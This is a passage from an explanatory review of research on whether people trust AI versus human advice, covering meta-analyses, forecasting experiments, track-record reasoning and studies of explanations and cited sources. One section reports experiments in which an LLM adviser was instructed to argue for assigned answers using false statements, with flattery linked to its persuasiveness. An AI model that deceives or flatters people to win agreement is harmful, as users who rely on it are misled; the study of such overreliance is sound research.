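The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives results for each combination of the two conditions. The table shows the averages after the researchers removed eight extreme results. The brackets show the range in which about 80 percent of similar studies should fall.

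| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

The averages fit the account well, but the ranges are wide, so some studies should find that people prefer humans even where both conditions hold. A need for personal treatment also seems to matter only when people would otherwise have chosen the machine. It has no measurable effect when they already think the machine is worse.

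"Seen as more capable" here reflects ratings by a group of coders, not by the participants in the 163 studies. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that the coders rated each situation for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task required. Participants may have disagreed with the coders, and with one another. One rating per situation can't capture differences like the one MIT Sloan describes in hiring, where a recruiter may regard the ranking of CVs as impersonal while an applicant regards it as very personal.

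The supplement also tests whether other descriptions of the tasks produce the same pattern. When the researchers used how emotional a task was instead of its need for personal treatment, the pattern disappeared. Where coders thought AI was more capable, d was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and neither differs reliably from zero. This suggests that people may avoid machines on emotional matters mainly because they think machines are bad at them, which would refine Castelo's finding.

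The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, so it says little about chatbots built on LLMs.

### How much reluctance remains

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a mild average preference for humans (d = −0.21) that had weakened over time. The table's figures come from *Descriptive Statistics*, their published analysis output, which includes studies published up to 2023.

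| Published | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no figure |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the 2020s, people judged AI about as competent as humans. They still felt less warmly towards it and were less inclined to use it, though these gaps had shrunk. The claim that aversion has almost vanished is therefore true only of judgments of competence. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 1,191 results on customer service, reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

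Here too, people preferred human advice when it came from an expert (d = −0.27), but had almost no preference when it came from a non-expert (d = 0.01). This partly reconciles Logg's findings with Larkin's, although Logg's participants favoured the algorithm rather than being indifferent.

Two other distinctions mattered less than the experiments on taste and individuality would suggest. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones. It was −0.13 when the AI recognised what was unique about the person and −0.24 when it did not. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. The studies being compared also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against Castelo and Longoni.

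*Not all AI is created equal* also reports that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the evidence looks thin when each feature of realism is considered separately. Studies that measured actual behaviour found a d of −0.14, against −0.23 for the rest, and studies where participants' choices had real consequences found −0.16, against −0.22. Field studies found slightly more aversion than others, −0.25 against −0.21. None of these differences is statistically reliable, and only 21 of the 440 results came from the field.

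Li, Lai and Wang (2025) provide some support for one of these points in *From Tools to Agents*. They pooled 287 results and found an average d of −0.15, with greater acceptance of AI in studies that rewarded participants for accuracy or performance. People with money at stake may think harder about which adviser is better. Only 7 of the 287 results came from real settings, so evidence on what people do outside experiments is sparse here too.

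#### When a preference for humans is reasonable

A negative d doesn't show that people are making a mistake. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* points out that researchers define algorithm aversion in quite different ways. Some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while the meta-analyses count any preference for humans as aversion.

Zehnle and colleagues' results make it possible to roughly separate sensible preferences for human advice from mistaken ones. When the AI performed worse than the human, people sensibly preferred the human (d = −0.53). When the two performed equally well, some aversion to the AI remained (d = −0.23). When the AI performed better, the effect was indistinguishable from no preference (d = −0.11). People evidently respond to relative performance, but the measurable preference for humans disappears only when the AI is better. The coding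 includes no performance comparison for more than 60 percent of the results, so the overall average mixes sensible and mistaken choices in unknown proportions.

Li and colleagues similarly found that people were much more accepting of AI when they saw it as more capable than humans. Whether the AI was reliable, meaning that it made few errors, had no measurable effect. A low error rate may mean little to people who don't know how often a human would be wrong. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law-journal study of whether people want a human or an algorithm to decide, found that people often chose the algorithm, and that relative costs and benefits affected their choices even more than relative accuracy. People also tended to stay with whichever option they already had by default.

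### Judging advice and having to act on it

Some of these studies ask people what they think of a piece of advice, and others ask whether they would take it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally prefer human advice when they must accept or reject it, but show no significant preference when they only evaluate it. For example, people rate an AI-generated health plan as highly as a human one, but are more likely to adopt a plan when a human recommends it. The preference for human advice weakens when the decision feels remote, perhaps because it has little personal relevance.

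The British trial is consistent with this. Three-quarters of participants said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but the trial had no human adviser for comparison, and participants might have been even more willing to follow a doctor's advice.

A larger meta-analysis, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), does seem to contradict it. The paper pooled 943 results on robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing roles, and found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but choose them and buy from them as they would from humans. This preference for humans in opinions but not in behaviour is the reverse of the pattern among bystanders and decision-makers.

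The reviews may conflict partly because they define behaviour differently. Gelbrich and colleagues group stated intentions with opinions and count only what customers did as behaviour, while Li and colleagues group intentions with behaviour. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes, but without the adjustment the two did not differ reliably. If people say they would refuse a machine's advice but then accept it, Gelbrich and colleagues' method will show acceptance in behaviour and Li and colleagues' will show reluctance, even with identical participants.

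The decisions also differ in how much is at stake. Accepting a coffee from a robot or a product recommendation from a website is usually much less risky than adopting a health plan. The bystander review found that people's preference for humans weakens when a decision matters less to them, so a set of studies about shopping should show a weaker preference than a set that includes medicine.

Results for machine advisers are somewhat more favourable than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues found that people accept AI more when it only advises than when it carries out decisions itself. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.05 for systems with limited autonomy and −0.28 for those with extensive autonomy. People may mind a machine's involvement less when they make the final decision themselves.

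### Robots and software

The reviews also differ on whether people respond better to AI with a physical body. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worst to robots, with a d of −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants.

Only 13 of Zehnle's 440 results concern robots, so a few studies with unpopular robots could account for the second result. The reviews also sorted machines differently. Qin's coders asked whether the AI had a physical form, while Zehnle and colleagues grouped results under labels such as "robots", "assistants" and "systems". A self-driving car has a physical form, but a researcher could easily label it a system. Qin's meta-analysis includes several articles on such cars, along with others on restaurant service and on robots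 that make moral decisions. People may welcome a robot that serves food but object to one that decides whom to sacrifice in an accident, so the average for robots will depend on how many studies there are of each.

The outcomes that researchers measured could push the two reviews in opposite directions. Qin and colleagues found AI more popular in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. If robot studies mostly ask whether people like the robot, while algorithm studies more often record whether people follow its advice, that difference will partly explain why robots look better in Qin's review. In Zehnle's data, feelings were the most negative kind of response, so a group of robot studies that mostly measured feelings would look worse. To test this, researchers would need to compare robots and software on the same task with the same measure. Gelbrich and colleagues found that a feature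 that makes one type of machine more acceptable can make another less so, which is another reason to compare them directly.

It is hard to generalise about human-like features, for example. Castelo and colleagues found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more human in their emotional abilities. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI that looked human or used human-like language, though only 18 of their results involved such AI. Both findings could be right, because a program can seem good at understanding emotions without having a face or a friendly voice.

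Most people who ask AI for advice now use a general-purpose chatbot, which has no body but converses much like a person. Li and colleagues found that people accepted general-purpose AI more than specialised AI, although the researchers would have expected people to prefer specialists among human professionals. Familiarity may explain this, because someone who already uses a chatbot to write emails doesn't have to learn or pay for anything new to ask it about a mole. However, only 37 of the 287 results involved general-purpose AI.

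## What a track record does to trust

People who have seen how an adviser's past recommendations turned out don't have to rely on assumptions, but they may still draw the wrong conclusions. In well-known experiments from 2015, people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it forecast better than they did. In experiments published in 2026, people kept accepting a chatbot's advice even though it had been wrong every time.

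### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In Study 1, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They received the same facts as the model about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success.

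Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Others saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third group did both, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus for all of the next ten students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The other studies varied the task, the payment and the human forecaster. The errors below are the average gaps between forecast and result in the paid round, measured in percentiles for the business students and in ranks for the US states.

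| Study | Participants | Forecast | Human forecaster | Model's error | Human's error | Bonus from model | Bonus from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | business student's percentile | the participant | 22.1 | 26.6 | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206, laboratory | business student's percentile | the participant | 22.6 | 28.6 | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410, online | state's rank for departing air passengers | the participant | 4.5 | 8.9 | $0.48 | $0.31 |
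| 3b | 1,036, online | state's rank for departing air passengers | the participant | 4.3 | 8.3 | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354, laboratory | business student's percentile | someone from Study 1 | 22.0 | 26.6 | $1.79 | $1.38 |

In the two airline studies, participants made a single paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In Study 2 everyone saw both records, and the researchers compared three payment rules. Participants chose the model less often when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

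Choosing the model would have earned people more in every study. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. People who had seen both the model's and the human's records chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model perform. The difference, roughly estimated from the paper's test statistics, was 40 percentage points in Study 1, 24 in Study 4 and 13 to 16 in the airline studies. Most of those who saw both records (610 of 741) had watched the model beat the human. Among them alone, the drop was still statistically reliable in all four studies except Study 3a.

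Watching the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human. In Study 1, average confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale after people saw it perform, while confidence in the human barely changed. People were then about equally confident in the two, and most chose the human.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In Study 3b, people with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen both forecasters expected about 16. The model ranked 6 correctly. For human forecasters, the estimates were 17 without practice and 9 with it, and the true figure was 2. Both estimates roughly halved, so people also learned that the task was hard for humans. But they were wrong to turn down the model, since it was still more accurate than the human forecasters.

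Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from humans. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later suggested a different explanation, summarised in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, that people accept human forecasters' more erratic performance because it offers a better chance of an exceptionally accurate forecast. This explanation doesn't fit the 2015 studies well, because participants there thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

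### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in the 2015 study had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, but people can usually adjust the advice they take. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether being able to adjust an imperfect model's forecasts makes people more willing to use it. In their first experiment, 288 people were asked to forecast how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, again in percentiles. The researchers told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change its forecasts, 32 percent chose to use the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it.

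How much people were allowed to adjust the forecasts hardly mattered. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The figure was 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent when the limit was 5, and 68 percent when it was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it.

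To find out what adjusting costs in accuracy, the researchers ran a two-round experiment with 818 people. In the first round they assigned each person a method. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than people who could adjust them freely. In the second round, participants chose their own method from a short list:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
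|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment added no measurable error, free adjustment added about 2 percentiles, and ignoring the model added about 6. More careful people may have preferred certain methods, so these differences don't show exactly how each method would affect the same person's error. Still, they suggest that even free adjustment is worth allowing if people would otherwise abandon the model.

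Letting people adjust a model's forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy. In an experiment on the airline task, some participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. Of these participants, 77 percent chose to use the model, compared with 47 percent of those who could not change its forecasts. But the group that could make changes forecast no better, partly because some of the changes were large and wrong. Large changes can help when people have information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors, while their small ones did not help.

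Adjusting also changed how people reacted to mistakes. After the first round of the two-round experiment, participants learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only those who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. When they chose again, 12 percent of them opted for the unchanged model, compared with 30 percent of those who had been free to adjust. (These results come from the manuscript, which has four experiments. The version that Dietvorst and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2018 has three.)

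### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

The business-school participants learned about the model's errors by watching it, while the people who forecast maths scores started with a figure from the researchers. A person can have both kinds of information, and the two may conflict. For example, a company might advertise that its symptom checker is right 90 percent of the time, when a user has found it right in only six of ten cases.

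Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied a model's stated and observed accuracy in large randomised experiments. Stated accuracy was the model's claimed score on test data not used to train it, and observed accuracy was how often participants saw it predict correctly. The researchers measured how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's, and asked how much they trusted it.

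Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with what people observed. An advertised score may therefore influence new users a good deal and experienced users less. The experiments predate today's chatbots and used models that made predictions without discussing them.

### Chatbots that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

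Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

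The table shows how many switched on this final question.

| Experiment | Adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
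| 4 | GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, differed only in whether students were told the right answers. Students who were told followed an adviser with a perfect record more than one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. The final question was the one each student had felt least sure about, taken from either the questions they had got right or those they had got wrong, which helps to explain why so many switched.

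Experiment 3 was a harder test of the adviser's influence. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the LLM always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent of students gave up their correct answer if the LLM had been right before, and 21 percent did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

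The 67 percent is therefore a measure of overreliance. Those students had good reason to trust the adviser, but they couldn't tell from its record that its fifth answer was wrong. They learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, which helps calibration, but feedback didn't improve their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For students with the reliable adviser, it probably made accepting the wrong fifth answer more likely.

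Students reacted less to the bad record than they should have. On a question with two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the adviser fail all four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent still took its advice on the final question. They were unsure of their own answers and did not ignore the adviser's arguments despite their low opinion of it.

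Students without feedback also noticed some errors. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3, when the LLM disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But they were no more suspicious of it on the final question, even though they had resisted some of its false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm that it had been wrong.

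#### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The decision-makers were 263 US adults recruited online, and the human advisers were other participants. The researchers told GPT-5 and the human advisers which answer to argue for in the same way. Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the decision-maker from the start.

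This result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a doctor or a mortgage broker. The human advisers had no special knowledge, and in almost half the conversations they were arguing against the answer they themselves had given. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The decision-makers did not know which kind of adviser they had, although 94 percent of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. The experiment therefore reflects differences in what the advisers wrote at least as much as people's attitudes to machines.

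A good record made people more likely to follow the LLM but made little difference for human advisers. On the final question, 90 percent of people followed GPT-5 after four right answers and 55 percent after two, while the figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see an LLM as more consistent, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its future ones. Or people may have given human advisers little credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning.

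#### How far the results apply

The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one US university. The older adults in Experiment 4 always received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without it comes only from the students. All four experiments used puzzles that had no bearing on the participants' lives, and nobody earned more for being right. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would presumably think harder about the advice and might look it up. All five conversations took place in one session, and most lasted only about a minute, whereas many people use the same chatbot for months.

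The advisers were also unusual, since commercial chatbots aren't normally instructed to defend false answers and few would be wrong five times in a row. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes may be easier to spot than deliberate deception, or harder if the rest of its reasoning is sound. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may argue better. Flattery in the advisers' messages was associated with success, but the researchers did not vary it experimentally.

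### Why the 2015 and 2026 results differ

In both sets of experiments, people started with a high opinion of the machine and lowered it after seeing errors, even though people seem to have abandoned good algorithms in the earlier set and kept following bad ones in the later set. People in 2015 who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before people had any feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50 percent. Further successes raised GPT-5's figure only slightly.

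In both, errors also reduced people's reliance on the machine more than their reliance on humans. In Experiment 4, people followed GPT-5 on the final question 35 percentage points less often when it had been right half the time than when it had always been right. For human advisers, the difference was only 6 points. This resembles the 2015 finding that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. But reliance on GPT-5 started so high that, even after two errors, people followed it about as often as they followed a human.

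Differences in design can explain the rest. Numerical forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong, whereas an adviser that chooses between two answers can have a perfect record. Participants in Study 1 who watched the model saw 15 forecasts that missed by about 23 percentiles on average. The 2015 model also produced only a number, while the LLMs gave arguments for their answers. In Experiment 3, some groups received a one-line message naming an answer instead of a conversation, and far fewer of them switched. With feedback, 25 percent followed the message after a perfect record and 6 percent after a record of constant errors.

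The studies also gave participants different choices. Participants in 2015 had to decide whether to let the model make a whole series of forecasts, or one paid forecast, before seeing what it would predict. Participants in 2026 received the advice before making each decision, one question at a time. The experiments on adjustment show that people are much more willing to use a model when they keep some control.

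In the 2015 study, people were wrong to lose trust in the model because it was still better than the human. Losing trust was reasonable in the 2026 experiments, where the adviser was right half the time on questions with two answers, which is no better than guessing. None of the four experiments tested a chatbot that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time, clearly better than the person but visibly imperfect. Such a chatbot is probably closer to what people ordinarily use, and the 2015 result would predict that people overreact to its mistakes and make worse decisions as a result.

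### What a run of right answers can show

Even a person who receives perfect feedback and reasons flawlessly may be slow to learn how reliable an adviser is. Suppose a homeowner wants to know whether a chatbot's answers about household repairs are right 90 percent of the time or only 70 percent, and the first five are all right. A 90 percent adviser gets five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a 70 percent adviser with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The evidence therefore favours the 90 percent figure by about 3.5 to 1.

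If the homeowner thought both possibilities equally likely at the start, the chance that this is the better adviser is now 3.5 / 4.5, or 78 percent. That leaves more than one chance in five that the chatbot is the worse adviser, which is wrong three times as often as the better one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take twelve right answers in a row, which even the 90 percent adviser would manage only 28 percent of the time. A more typical record of 18 right answers out of 20 gives odds of about 10 to 1.

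Errors are more informative than correct answers. The 70 percent adviser is wrong 30 percent of the time and the 90 percent adviser 10 percent, so a single wrong answer shifts the odds by a factor of 3 towards the worse one, and it takes more than four right answers to offset that. If the homeowner's sixth answer is wrong, the odds fall from 3.5 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, which cancels almost all the evidence from the first five.

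So it can be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it, because someone who expects a machine to be very good should react strongly when it fails. This may partly explain the fall in confidence in 2015, when people expected far more exact forecasts than the model could deliver, but it doesn't justify choosing a human forecaster who made even larger errors.

The calculation also shows that the 2026 experiments made it easy to learn how reliable an adviser was. Four right answers in a row are 16 times as likely from an adviser that is always right as from one that is right half the time, but only 2.7 times as likely from a 90 percent adviser as from a 70 percent one. Competing chatbots may well differ by less than 20 percentage points, and no one could tell them apart after a few questions.

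All this assumes that the questions are equally hard and that the chatbot stays the same. If the homeowner's first five questions were so easy that both kinds of adviser would get them right, the homeowner can't tell from the five correct answers which kind the chatbot is. A record on leaking taps may also be a poor guide to advice on wiring, and an update to the chatbot can make the whole record out of date.

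### Outcomes that come late or never

People get much worse feedback on many important choices than on a repair, which either works or doesn't. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary and career advice may come late, and that many other things affect whether a job application or a business decision succeeds. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

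The delay alone can make it impossible to learn whether an adviser is reliable. The couple choosing a mortgage would find out how a five-year deal compared with the alternatives only when it ended. Collecting the twelve successes in a row that give odds of 20 to 1 would therefore take 60 years, and by then the chatbot they first consulted would no longer exist.

Luck weakens the evidence further. Suppose that good career advice leads to a good result 60 percent of the time, and bad advice 40 percent of the time. An adviser whose advice is good in 90 percent of cases then produces good results 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). For a 70 percent adviser, the figure is 54 percent. Five good results in a row favour the better adviser by only 1.4 to 1, instead of 3.5 to 1. A person who gets a better job after following a chatbot's advice will probably give the chatbot more credit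 than the result justifies.

People also rarely learn how the option they turned down would have gone. An investor who sells a fund on a chatbot's advice can check the fund's price a year later, but someone who leaves a relationship on a chatbot's advice can't find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

When people don't see outcomes, they may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In earlier experiments with human advisers, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people gave more weight to advisers who confidently agreed with them. This favoured the more accurate advisers when people's own answers were mostly right. But judging by agreement fails on subjects that people know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask about. In the 2026 experiments, participants were wrong on half the questions they discussed and the adviser agreed with them on half, so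 agreement didn't indicate how accurate the adviser was. Participants' trust stayed near its high starting level.

Pooling results from many people can partly solve the problem. A researcher who asks a chatbot 1,000 questions with known answers can easily distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 70 percent, which no single user could do. The researcher can then tell users how accurate the chatbot was, but that figure is useful only if the test questions resemble their own.

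## What explanations do to acceptance and to judgment

People who don't know how often a chatbot has been right can still read the reasons it gives. If a couple asks whether to fix their mortgage for two years or five, the chatbot usually adds a paragraph or two about interest rates and early-repayment charges to its recommendation. These reasons could make the couple more willing to accept the recommendation whether it is good or bad, or they could help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

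Researchers separate the effect of explanations on acceptance from their effect on judgment by comparing how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose borrowers accept 60 percent of a chatbot's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones when it gives no reasons. If adding reasons raises both figures by 15 points, to 75 and 55 percent, borrowers have become more accepting without judging the answers any better. If the figures instead become 70 and 30 percent, their judgment has improved, because the gap has doubled from 20 points to 40.

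The effect of reasons on accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right half the time, borrowers judge 60 percent of its answers correctly without reasons, 60 percent with reasons that only persuade, and 70 percent with reasons that improve judgment. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the figures are 60, 72 and 70 percent. So when the adviser is good, an explanation that only persuades can lead to higher accuracy than one that improves judgment. Readers can't tell from a study's final accuracy alone which kind of explanation it tested.

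### Highlighted words and mazes

Much early research had this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found that in each one the machine would have done better alone. In one study, people working alone correctly identified hotel reviews as genuine or fake 51 percent of the time. The machine was right 87 percent of the time, and people with its help were right 75 percent of the time. Anything that made those people accept more of the machine's advice would have made them more accurate.

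For their own experiments, they used a machine about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Those who had the machine's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation. For the LSAT, one of the researchers had prepared a sentence or two in support of the recommended choice, even when that choice was wrong.

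On the beer reviews, people were 82 percent accurate alone and the machine was 84 percent accurate. With the machine's recommendation and confidence score, people reached 89 percent. Adding an explanation of the recommendation made no measurable difference to overall accuracy on the beer reviews, where people scored 88 percent, or on the other two tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the machine was right and lower it when the machine was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped people catch the machine's mistakes, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes unaided.

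Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail to improve judgment because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. For example, someone answering a question about a long passage still has to read the passage to check the explanation.

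Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations help people reject wrong AI suggestions. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who didn't. In the small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no measurable difference, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

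Explanations work unusually well for a large maze, because checking a drawn path is much quicker than the long process of solving the maze, and every wrong path contains a visible error. A repayment calculation is somewhat similar, since the couple can redo the sum. But the claim that five-year deals suit cautious people reads the same whether the advice is good or bad.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

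Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots write. They asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared these replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on LLMs.

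Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer of each kind, so half the answers were wrong. Participants did not learn how often Theta was right or whether their own answers were correct.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
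| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

"Accepted" here means only that the participant's answer matched Theta's, because participants gave no initial answer. In most rows, participants accepted wrong answers at least about as often as right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

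Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, so explanations mostly persuaded people to accept answers whether or not they were right. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. In the statistical analysis, the effect of sources differed between right and wrong answers, but the effect of explanations did not detectably differ.

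Explanations also made people feel they knew enough. When there were no sources, an explanation raised participants' average rating of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 for right answers, and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71 to 28 percent for right answers, and from 65 to 28 percent for wrong ones, where a question might have exposed the error.

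*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on whether people notice AI errors, suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the maze results, although participants in Theta's experiment opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases that included links. Those links led to real, relevant pages, but links to invented or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer more convincing.

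More detailed evidence does not necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) describes an interface that divides an LLM's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, and marks the claims in the answer that the papers don't support. In the study, 26 researchers edited LLM-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. With PaperTrail, they trusted the LLM less but did not edit its text measurably more. The amount of editing is a crude measure, since correcting one false sentence may matter more than rewriting a page. The researchers also had limited time, and their comments suggest that the extra information cluttered the screen, so checking may still have taken too much effort.

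#### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given in the explanation, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent.

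The researchers see contradictions as a useful warning sign that software could highlight. But they did not add or remove any, so the three questions that had them may have differed from the others in some other way. Participants also accepted these answers 70 percent of the time, even though the next few lines refuted them. With no explanation, people accepted wrong answers hardly more often, at 73 percent. The explanations came from a 2024 model, and if newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will get this warning less often, even when the answer is wrong.

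#### When the chatbot is usually right

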